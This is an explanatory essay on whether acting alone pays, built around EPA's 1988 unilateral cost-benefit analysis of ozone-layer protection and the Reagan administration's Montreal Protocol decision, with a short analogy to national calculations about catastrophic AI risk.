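# Does acting alone pay? National cost-benefit calculations for ozone protection and for AI risk

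## What a unilateral cost-benefit calculation is

A unilateral cost-benefit calculation compares a measure's benefits and costs to one country, assuming no other country adopts the same measure. Governments do ordinary cost-benefit calculations for many rules whose effects stay mostly at home, such as workplace safety standards. The unilateral version matters when a harm crosses borders and a government must decide whether to act alone.

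The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made one such calculation when it was writing rules to protect the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that the rules would bring Americans about $1.4 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, even if no other country acted. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports projections that the world would lose 50 percent of its ozone by 2100 with no controls anywhere, and 49 percent with American controls alone. By the EPA's figures, the rules were worth about 65 times their cost to the United States, even though on their own they would barely reduce the ozone loss by the end of the century.

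The firms that build the most capable AI systems are in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China. Some of the harms people fear from these systems are catastrophic, meaning mass death or worse, and could happen because someone misuses a system or because humans lose control of one. No single country can remove that danger while others go on building. The question is whether the benefits to one country of reducing the danger alone would still exceed its costs. EPA faced the same kind of question about ozone in 1988, but the numbers for AI are much harder to find.

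### CFCs, halons and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the working fluid in refrigerators, because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. CFCs later went into air conditioners, aerosol sprays, foams and solvents for electronics, while the related halons went into fire-fighting equipment. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, which are too stable to break down near the ground, drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. A loose oxygen atom then removes that oxygen from the chlorine, which can go on to destroy another ozone molecule. Bromine from halons does the same. As the ozone thins, more ultraviolet-B (UV-B) light reaches the ground, where it damages DNA. EPA cited studies predicting that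 each 1 percent rise in UV-B would raise cases of the common and rarely fatal skin cancers by 1 to 3 percent, and cases of melanoma, the deadlier kind, by 0.5 to 1 percent. Most of the gases stay in the air for decades or longer, so the world would have had to cut emissions of the two main CFCs by about 85 percent just to hold their concentrations steady.

EPA's unilateral case supposed that the United States would keep to the original terms of the Montreal Protocol and that no other country would. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol in September 1987. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original terms. Each party had to freeze its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from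 July 1998. It also had to freeze halon consumption at the 1986 level from about 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head could delay each step by ten years. Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and any party could go further than the treaty required.

### The parts of the calculation

A national calculation starts from a baseline, the future that analysts expect without the measure. EPA projected that CFC use would grow from its 1980s level until 2050, in line with its past relationship to income per head, and then stay level. The benefit of a rule is the difference between the baseline and the future with the rule, so a gloomier baseline makes any effective measure look better. A unilateral calculation also needs an assumption about other countries, usually that they carry on as they would have anyway. But production may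 move to countries without the rule, which economists call leakage, or other governments may copy the country that went first.

Skin cancer accounted for nearly all the benefit that EPA counted. To compare avoided deaths with dollars spent, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* page explains with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. EPA notes that its rules typically change a person's yearly risk by no more than 1 in 1,000. The figure describes what people would pay for small changes in risk like these, not what they would pay to escape certain death, so it may not apply to a catastrophe that poses much larger risks.

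The economist Kip Viscusi, who developed the modern method of valuing a death, recounts its history in Merrefield's *Q&A*. Until about 1980, US agencies valued a death mainly by the lost earnings, which came to a few hundred thousand dollars. Using that figure, a rule on hazardous chemicals in the workplace failed its cost-benefit test, and the White House budget office rejected it. Viscusi substituted his own figure of three to four million dollars, based on the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. The benefits rose tenfold and the rule was approved. EPA used $3 million in 1988, and Viscusi says that agencies across the federal government now use more than $10 million. However, Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that EPA, in a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions, said it would stop putting a money value on avoided health harms while it considered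 other techniques. If analysts reran the ozone calculation today, it could show far larger benefits than in 1988 or no dollar benefit for health at all, depending on which practice they followed.

Costs tend to come early and benefits late. To compare them, analysts shrink future sums by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, and the result is the present value:

present value = future sum ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

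At a discount rate of 7 percent, $200 million one year from now counts as $187 million today, in an example from *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* by OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The effect is small over one year, but it compounds. The same $200 million fifty years from now is worth about $6.8 million today at 7 percent and about $74 million at 2 percent. The choice of rate alone can therefore determine whether a government finds it worthwhile to prevent cancers or catastrophes half a century away. EPA used 2 percent for ozone. Federal guidance from 2023 also specified 2 percent, but an executive order by President Trump revoked that guidance and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

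The last choice is whose gains to count. EPA counted ozone benefits only for people in the United States, although American cuts would have protected skin everywhere else too. It did include Americans not yet born, up to a birth year of 2075. Where to draw these boundaries is a convention and can change. The 2023 guidance kept the focus mainly on US citizens and residents, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, though *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* points out that agencies could in some cases count effects on foreigners abroad. A measure that also helps the rest of the world is harder to justify on a purely national count, which leaves out the benefits abroad.

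Passing the test means only that the country's total gains exceed its total costs, so some people in the country may still lose. The winners could, in principle, compensate the losers and still come out ahead, as EPA puts it, but the test does not ensure that they do.

### Public goods and the prisoner's dilemma

An intact ozone layer is a public good, because no country can be excluded from its benefits and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what others receive. Countries are tempted to free-ride on public goods, since a country that contributes nothing still receives the protection that others provide. This can suggest that no country will act without a treaty that binds the rest. Such a situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

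Whether a public good creates a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Suppose two identical countries, A and B, can each cut emissions at a cost of 3 units to itself. The table shows A's net payoff, first if each cut gives each country 2 units of benefit and then if it gives each country 5.

| | A's result if a cut is worth 2 | A's result if a cut is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country cuts | 0 | 0 |
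| Only A cuts | −1 | 2 |
| Only B cuts | 2 | 5 |
| Both cut | 1 | 7 |

When a cut is worth 2, A does better by not cutting, whether or not B cuts. B reasons the same way, so both end at 0 when they could have had 1, which is the prisoner's dilemma. When a cut is worth 5, A does better by cutting, whether or not B does. B can still free-ride on A, but A has no reason to wait for B.

Sunstein argues that the ozone problem was of the second kind for the United States and some other countries. The United States would have gained from complying with the Montreal terms even if no other nation had, so it had no incentive to break the agreement. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Some influential analyses at the time found that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied. A treaty like that does not solve a prisoner's dilemma for the country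 either.

His point applies to particular countries, not to all of them. By Sunstein's own account, European governments wanted only a freeze on CFCs in the run-up to Montreal, and developing countries needed payments before they would agree to cuts. The treaty mattered because it brought in countries whose own calculations were less favourable, and because their cuts made the American gain much larger. The example in the table also assumes that the benefits of the two cuts add up, which is roughly right for a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere. If the first cut were instead worth 5 to each country and a second added only 1, A would still cut if B did not, but A would much rather B made the cut. That isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still cause delay while each country waits for the other.

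### The formula, and what is unknown for AI

For a danger that may or may not come about, the calculation reduces to one line:

**national net benefit = (attributable risk reduction × value of the national loss avoided) − cost of the measure**

The attributable risk reduction is how much the country's own action lowers the probability of the catastrophe. The value of the loss is the present value of what the catastrophe would cost that country's own people. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest reduction at which the measure pays for itself. At that point the net benefit is zero, so the break-even reduction equals the measure's cost divided by the value of the loss. In a hypothetical example, if a catastrophe would kill 10 million of a country's people and each statistical life is worth $10 million, the loss is $100 trillion before discounting. A measure that costs $10 billion then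 breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000.

The ozone calculation had the same form, except that analysts treated the harm as a steady stream of cancers and estimated how much of it would go away. American action alone could remove a good part of it for a while. In the projections Sunstein gives, it would have avoided about a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050, but only about a fiftieth of the loss expected by 2100. For AI, all three terms of the formula are in doubt.

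A unilateral cost-benefit calculation needs an estimate of how much risk one country can remove. The United States accounted for nearly half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, and a kilogram of a given CFC does the same damage wherever it is released, so analysts could work out the effect of American cuts from measurable quantities. Nobody has a comparable quantity for AI risk. A country that makes its own firms more careful may remove a large share of the danger or only shift it abroad. In models of an AI race, it may even raise the total danger by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

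The size of the loss is uncertain in different ways for ozone depletion and AI. EPA could start from the more than 500,000 cases of common skin cancers and the 25,000 cases of melanoma in the United States each year, and from studies of how those numbers change with UV-B exposure. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its likelihood and scale rely on argument and judgement. The loss from AI could also be so large that a value of life derived from small everyday risks would no longer apply.

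To estimate the cost of protecting the ozone layer, EPA's engineers priced substitutes, recycling and redesigned products one industry at a time. Sunstein notes that the actual cost was still lower than the agency expected because of technological innovation. The cost of some AI measures, such as testing a system before its release or securing it against theft, could be estimated in a similar way. Other measures would slow AI development itself, and a government would then have to estimate the value of the income, and perhaps the military position, that its country gave up.

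## The EPA's calculation for the United States acting alone

*Statement of Eileen Claussen* (Claussen, 1987), a draft of an EPA official's testimony to the Senate, presented preliminary costs and benefits four months before countries signed the Montreal Protocol. EPA issued a fuller draft analysis with its proposed rule in December 1987, received 497 comments, and then revised its estimates of costs and of future CFC use. It published the final Regulatory Impact Analysis on 1 August 1988, together with the rule that applied the Montreal terms in the United States.

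EPA compared seven sets of controls with a future without controls. Six assumed that most other countries would act too. The seventh assumed that the United States would act alone, and EPA presented it "for comparison purposes only" because the treaty already existed. The table shows this case beside the treaty case. The figures are present values in billions of 1985 dollars, and they count only benefits to Americans born before 2075.

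| | Treaty | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer deaths avoided | 3,440 | 1,324 |
| Skin cancer treatment and lost work avoided | 74 | 28 |
| Cataracts avoided | 3 | 1 |
| Less damage to crops, fish, plastics and ports | 58 | 20 |
| **Total benefits** | **3,575** | **1,373** |
| **Cost to the United States** | **21** | **21** |
| **Net benefits** | **3,554** | **1,352** |

The benefits are about 170 times the cost under the treaty and about 65 times the cost if the United States acts alone. The cost is the same in both cases because American firms and consumers make the same changes whether or not other countries do. In this calculation, other countries' cuts were therefore worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans.

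EPA based its $21 billion cost estimate on the assumption that industries would adopt replacements for CFCs quickly. It estimated that slow adoption would raise the cost to $40 billion, which would lower the benefit-cost ratios to about 89 to 1 and 34 to 1.

### From ozone to dollars

The EPA estimated how emissions would affect ozone, how ozone loss would affect ultraviolet light, and how many cancers and deaths the added light would cause. It then put a dollar value on the deaths. For the first step, it used a simplified version of an atmospheric model. The model projected that the world would lose half its ozone by 2075 with no controls, about 27 percent if the United States acted alone, and about 2 percent under the treaty.

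Ultraviolet light at the ground rises faster than ozone falls. The EPA projected that by 2075 damaging ultraviolet radiation would be 157 percent higher with no controls, 83 percent higher if the United States acted alone and 4 percent higher under the treaty. These figures weight each wavelength by how much it damages DNA. Weighting by how readily each wavelength causes sunburn lowered the estimated benefits of the treaty by about 12 percent.

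To turn radiation into cancers, EPA used this formula:

**fractional change in cases = (1 + fractional change in exposure)^b − 1**

The exponent *b* is roughly the percentage rise in cases for each 1 percent rise in radiation. For squamous cell carcinoma, one of the two common skin cancers, EPA used 2.03 for men and 2.22 for women. A white man whose exposure rose by 83 percent would face about 3.4 times the usual risk of this cancer, and one whose exposure rose by 157 percent would face about 6.8 times. The exponents for basal cell carcinoma, the other common type, were 1.29 for men and 0.74 for women. For melanoma deaths, they were 0.42 for men and 0.29 for women. EPA applied these exponents to the white population by age, sex and region, and assumed that other Americans would get no extra skin cancers.

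The common skin cancers are rarely fatal, but there would have been a great many cases. The EPA assumed that 3.75 percent of squamous cases and 0.31 percent of basal cases would be fatal. At these rates, acting alone would prevent about 1.2 million deaths among Americans born before 2075, nearly nine in ten of them from squamous cell carcinoma. Melanoma accounts for only about 54,000. Much of the $1.4 trillion therefore depends on an exponent slightly above 2 and a fatality rate of 3.75 percent.

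The EPA raised its $3 million value per death by about 1.7 percent a year until 2075, in line with expected growth in income per head, reasoning that richer people pay more to reduce their risks. The increase almost cancels the 2 percent discount rate, so a death avoided in 2060 counts for nearly as much as one avoided in 1990. After 2075 the value stops rising and discounting has its full effect. Many of the deaths would come after 2075, so the average death avoided by acting alone is worth about $1.1 million in present value.

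EPA had less data for the smaller items. No public data existed on what skin cancer costs patients, so it asked a group of specialists, who estimated average costs of $4,000 for a basal case, $7,000 for a squamous case and $15,000 for a melanoma. It left out pain and suffering from skin cancer. It applied the results of soybean field trials to all the major crops, and a study of anchovy larvae to all commercial fish and shellfish. EPA called these methods "highly extrapolative".

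The smaller items still matter to the case for acting alone, because even without counting any avoided deaths, the other benefits total about $49 billion, which exceeds either estimate of the cost.

EPA counted as costs the extra resources that firms would need to make the same goods without CFCs, including new equipment, retooling and training. It did not count the higher prices that consumers would pay to CFC producers, because that money moves from one group of Americans to another. It estimated these transfers at $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion up to 2000. EPA also listed costs that it could not estimate, such as temporary layoffs, administration and unknown hazards from the substitutes.

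### Why a delay was worth paying for

The table gives EPA's projections of the percentage of the world's ozone lost since 1985.

| Year | No controls | United States alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2050 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| 2075 | 50.0 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| 2100 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 1.2 |

If the United States acted alone, the world would still lose half its ozone, in about 2100 instead of about 2075, because growing use of CFCs and halons in other countries would make up for the American cut. EPA assumed that CFC use in every region would rise by 2.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2050. Before 2000, it assumed faster growth in some developing countries, including 15 percent a year in China and India until 1992 and 10 percent from then on. Without the American cut, world use of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, would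 rise from about 1 billion kilograms in 1986 to more than 7 billion in 2050. Ozone loss would continue even after use levels off in 2050, because the gases would still enter the air faster than they break down.

A 25-year delay is valuable because skin cancer depends on the radiation people receive during their own lives. The EPA's tables give extra deaths by date of birth, so we can work out which Americans the delay would have helped.

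| Americans born | Extra deaths with no controls | Avoided by the United States alone | Avoided by the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1985 | 66,000 | 21,000 (32%) | 49,000 (74%) |
| 1986–2029 | 856,000 | 396,000 (46%) | 816,000 (95%) |
| 2030–2074 | 2,818,000 | 788,000 (28%) | 2,784,000 (99%) |
| 2075 or later (deaths up to 2165) | 1,464,000 | 78,000 (5%) | 1,460,000 (over 99%) |

The generation born between 1986 and 2029 gains the largest share because the gap between the two ozone projections is widest when its members are older. People born after 2075 gain almost nothing because the projections nearly converge before most of these people reach the age when skin cancer is common.

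Fewer than 2 percent of the deaths avoided by acting alone would be among people already alive in 1985. On EPA's figures, the benefits to just these people would still have exceeded the cost. Avoiding 21,000 deaths at $3 million each is worth $64 billion, and discounting would reduce this only modestly because the value assigned to each avoided death grows at nearly the discount rate. At the lower cost estimate, the benefits would be two or three times the cost, compared with 65 times when people not yet born are counted.

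EPA also had to decide where to stop counting. Cutting CFCs in 2070 costs money that year but prevents cancers for a century afterwards, so counting both costs and benefits only up to the same year would understate the rule's value. EPA therefore made two comparisons. The first, shown in the first table, set the benefits to people born before 2075 against costs up to 2075. The second set the health benefits to people born later, up to 2165, against costs from 2076 to 2165. In the treaty case, those later benefits were $680 billion and the costs were $7 billion to $13 billion. With the United States acting alone, the costs were the same but the benefits were only $53 billion. That is still at least four times the cost, but the advantage of acting alone is much smaller than in the first comparison.

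Part of the convergence comes from a limit in the model. EPA lacked the data to project ozone losses beyond 50 percent, so it capped them there and acknowledged that this understated the harm with no controls. Without the cap, the projected loss with no controls would have exceeded 50 percent by 2100, and the gap between it and the loss with the United States acting alone would have been wider than one percentage point. Once both projections reach the cap, American action has no further effect in the model. A higher cap might have added later benefits, and a lower one would have removed some that EPA counted. EPA tested different caps for the treaty case, where the value of deaths avoided was $1.9 trillion with a cap of 30 percent and $4.4 trillion with a cap of 95 percent. It did not repeat the test for the United States alone.

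### Going further than the treaty

The same analysis gives a less favourable result for another kind of unilateral action, in which all the parties halve their CFC use and the United States goes on to cut its own by 80 percent in 2003. EPA put the extra health benefit to Americans at $14 billion. It put the extra cost at $3 billion if industry adapted quickly and $25 billion if it adapted slowly, so the net result ranged from a gain of $11 billion to a loss of $11 billion.

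The first U.S. cut was therefore worth many times its cost even if no other country acted, but a further cut on top of everyone else's might have cost more than it was worth. Most of the damage that EPA projected came from decades of growth in CFC use. Merely freezing CFC use under a widely adopted agreement would have secured about 93 percent of the treaty's benefits, leaving little harm for a further U.S. cut to prevent.

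### How much the answer depended on the assumptions

EPA tested its results by changing one assumption at a time. Nearly all of these tests compared the treaty with no controls, and they counted only avoided cancer deaths as benefits. The table shows some of the most important tests, with the benefit first and the cost second, in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Treaty | United States alone |
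|---|---|---|
| Standard (2% discount rate, $3 million per death) | 3,440 / 21 | 1,324 / 21 |
| 1% discount rate | 10,908 / 35 | not tested |
| 6% discount rate | 54 / 5 | not tested |
| $2 million per death | 2,293 / 21 | not tested |
| Weaker response of cancer to radiation | 1,845 / 21 | not tested |
| Value per death rises half as fast | 1,746 / 21 | not tested |
| Death rates from all causes fall 75% by 2100 | 1,110 / 21 | not tested |
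| 1% discount rate and $12 million per death | 47,148 / 35 | 16,876 / 35 |
| 6% discount rate and $2 million per death | 36 / 5 | 19 / 5 |

The discount rate made the most difference. Raising it from 2 percent to 6 percent cut the value of the deaths avoided from $3.4 trillion to $54 billion, because most of the deaths would occur far in the future. The cost also fell, from $21 billion to $5 billion, since much of it would come decades later. EPA gave the benefit-cost ratio at 6 percent as about 12 to 1 (the rounded figures in its table give 11).

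EPA tested the United States alone only in the two combined cases at the bottom of the table. In one, it valued a death at $12 million because some economists had argued for much higher values when people do not choose the risk. The other was the less favorable to acting alone, but the benefits were still $19 billion against costs of $5 billion, or nearly 4 to 1. EPA did not test acting alone at a 6 percent discount rate and the standard $3 million per death. Because the benefit is proportional to the value of a death, the benefits in that case would be about $28 billion, or nearly 6 to 1.

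Rough arithmetic suggests that the benefits of acting alone would have fallen to about the level of the costs only if a high discount rate, a low value per death, a weak response of cancer to radiation and slow adaptation by industry had all coincided. The weaker cancer response cut the treaty benefits to a little over half, and the same cut would reduce the $19 billion to about $10 billion. Slow adaptation almost doubled the cost at a 2 percent discount rate, and a similar increase at 6 percent would bring the cost close to $10 billion too.

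### What the calculation left out

For the case in which the United States acted alone, EPA assumed that CFC use in every other country would grow at the full baseline rate. Actual growth could have been faster because of leakage, or slower if foreign firms had bought the substitutes that American firms developed.

EPA expected substitutes to spread in its other cases. It assumed that once many countries restricted CFCs, companies everywhere would shift their research money away from them, so that use in countries outside the treaty would grow at only three-eighths to one-half of the baseline rate. This partly explains why the value of the deaths avoided fell by less than 2 percent when EPA supposed that almost no developing countries would join the treaty. American action alone might have had some of the same effect, since the United States was a very large market, but EPA did not include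 any such effect in its calculation for that case.

The calculation assumed that American industry would turn away from CFCs as quickly if the United States acted alone as it would under the treaty. That may have been optimistic, because firms have less reason to develop a substitute for one national market than for the whole world. Without this shift in research, the American cost under the treaty rose from $21 billion to $51 billion. If the same cost applied to the United States acting alone, the benefit-cost ratio would be about 27 to 1.

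In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, convened by NASA, reported that ozone was already declining, but EPA said the findings came too late to use in its analysis. EPA also said that its models could not explain the hole that had appeared over Antarctica, and that ozone worldwide seemed to be falling faster than the models predicted.

The size of the discrepancy became clearer the next year, when the United Nations Environment Programme published an assessment (UNEP 1989) that put the measured ozone loss in the northern hemisphere at 3 to 5 percent between 1969 and 1988. EPA's model had projected a loss of only 2 percent by 2010 and excluded losses before 1985. Including the new findings would probably have raised the benefits of controls in general. The effect on the case for the United States acting alone is harder to judge, because faster depletion would have made each early cut more valuable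 but also brought forward the date when growth in other countries' emissions overwhelmed it.

*EPA’s 32 Trillion Negligible Risk* (2011), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, accused EPA of having "grossly overstated" the risks of ozone depletion. The accusation concerned rules from the early 1990s, but those rules relied on the same link between ultraviolet light and skin cancer as the 1988 analysis. For acting alone to have lost money, EPA would have had to overstate the total benefits by a factor of at least 34, or 65 at the lower cost.

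### What the phaseout cost

In *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000), the economist James Hammitt compared published forecasts of the marginal cost of reducing CFC use, meaning the cost of giving up one more unit, with estimates based on later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were far too high for the two main CFCs and slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent. Forecasts from August 1988, the month of EPA's final analysis, appear to have been too low.

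This complicates Sunstein's account, in which innovation made the actual cost lower than the EPA expected. His description fits the 1986 forecasts for the two main CFCs better than the 1988 forecasts. Forecasters may have overcorrected once they learned about the new substitutes, although the market prices also reflect a stricter policy than the EPA had analysed, since governments soon moved from halving CFCs to eliminating them.

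Opponents of that stricter policy expected it to be very expensive. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, forecast that ending CFC production by 1996 would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years in refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even if the cost were $99 billion, the benefits that EPA calculated for only halving American use would be about 14 times as large.

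Cost forecasts for other regulations have also often been wrong, usually too high. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared forecasts with later results for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. They found that the overestimates often arose because a rule reduced emissions less than expected, so the forecast benefits may also have been too high in those cases. In the ozone analysis, costs and benefits both fell when EPA assumed slower growth in CFC use. The cost of the treaty case fell from $21 billion to $18 billion, and the value of deaths avoided fell by a similar proportion.

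According to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), an EPA working paper, a record like this does not necessarily show that forecasters are biased, and neither does the finding that forecast costs are generally higher than actual ones.

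## Whether the ozone numbers explain American policy

The United States led the push for the Montreal Protocol in 1987 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Sunstein argues that national costs and benefits explain both decisions, because Montreal looked like a good bargain for Americans and Kyoto looked like a bad one. The economist Scott Barrett had compared the two treaties in a 1999 essay and reached similar conclusions, though by Sunstein's account he put more weight on enforcement and leakage.

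Kyoto required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level by about 2010. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the most likely cost to the United States at $325 billion if industrialised countries could trade emission permits with one another, and at $852 billion without effective trading. EPA's estimate for Montreal was $21 billion. Kyoto's benefits looked small by comparison. In the estimates Sunstein used, warming of 2.5°C would cost the United States 0.45 percent of its GDP, compared with 2.83 percent for Europe and 4.93 percent for India. Kyoto would also have prevented little of that warming, because developing countries did not have to cut their emissions.

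Other countries' positions on Kyoto fit the same pattern. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when its economic collapse had already taken them 30 percent below that. Germany accepted an 8 percent cut when its emissions were already down by 10 percent, mainly because industry in the former East Germany had collapsed. China and India accepted no limits.

The US Senate also treated ozone depletion and climate change differently. In 1987 it voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half, and their eventual near-elimination. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits.

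Sunstein argues that a rough sense of costs and benefits, accurate or not, shaped American policy, though he does not claim that senators studied cost-benefit tables. He also argues that formal analysis mattered inside the executive branch. This second claim is easier to check because many of the Reagan administration's papers on ozone are now public.

### The Council of Economic Advisers' memo

In November 1986 the State Department set out an American negotiating position that began with a freeze and could lead to a 95 percent cut. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments and White House offices began to oppose this position early in 1987, questioning the science and warning of harm to the economy.

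By April the negotiators had a draft treaty with a freeze, an automatic 20 percent cut and a further 30 percent cut. American agencies agreed on the freeze but disagreed about the 30 percent cut. The draft left open whether this cut would take effect only if countries voted for it, or unless they voted to stop it.

On 15 May 1987 Thomas Moore, a member of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, asked White House staff to add a paragraph on costs and benefits to the Cabinet's background paper. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, gave these estimates, counting Americans alive at the time and those born up to 2075:

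| Step | US skin cancer deaths avoided | Value of the deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 percent cut | 992,900 | about $1.3 trillion |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

Moore put the cost of the first step at no more than $13 billion, so its benefits were about 100 times its cost. He left out cataracts and non-fatal cancers, and including them would have raised the ratio. He gave no cost for the second step, noting only that the ratio would be much smaller.

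Moore counted only American gains, but he was valuing an international treaty, not the United States acting alone. EPA published its figures for the United States acting alone only after countries had signed the treaty, so those figures cannot have influenced Reagan's decision in June 1987. The evidence on skin cancer could have, because Moore took his death figures from a risk assessment that EPA had already completed.

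Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called the Council's study a "major break" in the dispute. He wrote that it dismayed the treaty's opponents and helped sway officials who had stayed out of the debate. The economists at the Council of Economic Advisers had at first doubted the wisdom of regulating, as they admitted in *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June. They compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf, but said that the data had persuaded them. Their support probably carried more weight than EPA's, since EPA could be suspected of wanting to regulate.

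The economists' calculation assumed that people would not start avoiding the sun and that doctors would not find better treatments for cancer. The Council prepared answers to possible objections on both points for a Cabinet committee meeting on 20 May, and these are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The economists acknowledged both assumptions but replied that people value being outdoors, so avoiding the sun would itself be a loss, and that nobody could predict the price of a medical breakthrough.

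That meeting did not settle the dispute. Secretary of State George Shultz urged Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the committee, to take the question to the president immediately, but Meese wanted to hear more from the other departments. Reagan met the committee on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and EPA supported, overruling Hodel and his allies.

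No document explains how Reagan decided. The National Security Archive infers that the cost-benefit analysis "must have" played a major role, but it also calls the days between the meeting and the decision something of a mystery. Benedick credited Shultz's personal interventions. Shultz's deputy, John Whitehead, wrote to the White House chief of staff on the evening of the meeting to argue for a strong treaty. The Iran-Contra hearings had weakened conservatives in the administration, and Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987.

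The ratio of 100 to 1 also applied to the less disputed part of the treaty. For the 30 percent cut, Moore gave a benefit figure but no cost figure, and said that a further scientific and economic review would come first. Reagan chose to make the cut automatic unless countries voted to stop it. The memo made it hard to argue that controls in general were not worth their cost, but it did little to help him choose between the two voting rules.

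Moore's figures also depended on how much officials counted the welfare of future generations. The economist Stephen DeCanio, who with Susan Woodward had written Moore a longer memo on the calculation, discusses this choice in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003). He argues that once officials adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Sunstein accepts that this complicates his picture of a self-interested country, though he points out that the future generations were American. The choice affected the size of the advantage more than its direction, since the treaty still easily passed EPA's later test at a 6 percent discount rate.

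### The threat of acting alone

Reagan's advisers expected controls even without a treaty. Nangle (1989) explains in *Stratospheric Ozone* that Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to require EPA to propose rules for any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. EPA did not have to show that harm had already happened, but it had to consider the cost and feasibility of the rules.

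In 1980 EPA gave notice that it might freeze emissions from uses other than aerosols, but it never completed the rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1984, arguing that the notice had already triggered EPA's duty to regulate. Under the settlement, EPA had to propose rules or justify not doing so by May 1987, a deadline the court later moved to 1 December. Any final rules were due by 1 August 1988. Senators also introduced bills in 1987 to phase out 95 percent of CFCs.

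EPA could still have decided against new rules, but much of the administration treated American controls as the likely result if talks failed. Shultz warned of "unilateral U.S. controls" in his letter to Meese. According to the background paper for the May meeting, an important reason to seek a treaty was to avoid the disadvantages of such controls to American industry. In its June talking points, the Council of Economic Advisers told Reagan that controls forced by Congress or the courts "would only disadvantage U.S. consumers" and make industry less competitive, while other producing countries got a free ride.

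The Council's warning is hard to reconcile with EPA's later estimate that acting alone would be worth 65 times its cost. The simplest explanation is that the Council was comparing American controls with a treaty, not with doing nothing. If the United States was going to restrict CFCs anyway, a treaty would add the benefits of other countries' cuts at no extra cost to Americans, and it would also restrict American firms' foreign competitors. Even an official who thought the danger to the ozone layer was exaggerated could prefer a treaty for these reasons.

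The way the president's economists described the ozone decision in 1987 weakens Sunstein's claim that it was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. EPA's figures support his claim, but the economists saw the choice in almost the opposite way, with the United States paying and other countries free-riding. If perceived costs and benefits drove policy, as Sunstein argues, then the economists' perceptions are the ones that matter. Those perceptions were a reason to want a treaty, but they don't show that anyone in the White House thought acting alone would pay.

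The legal threat better explains why the administration wanted a treaty than why it wanted a strict one. According to Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019), EPA and the State Department argued that industry could easily meet a 20 percent cut by recycling and conserving CFCs, but that cutting a further 30 percent would give firms a reason to develop substitutes. Militello sees the treaty as an attempt to make other countries adopt a level of protection that American law already required.

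Sunstein could reply that the Clean Air Act reflected a national view of costs and benefits. Before Congress amended it, American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, which cost them little. That is reasonable, but it would mean the important judgement was made ten years before the Council's calculation.

### Producers in the United States and Britain

The firms that made CFCs also changed their position. After scientists first warned of the danger in 1974, a senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was purely speculative. In 1980 American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against regulation. By 1986 the Alliance supported an international agreement, and DuPont backed a worldwide freeze.

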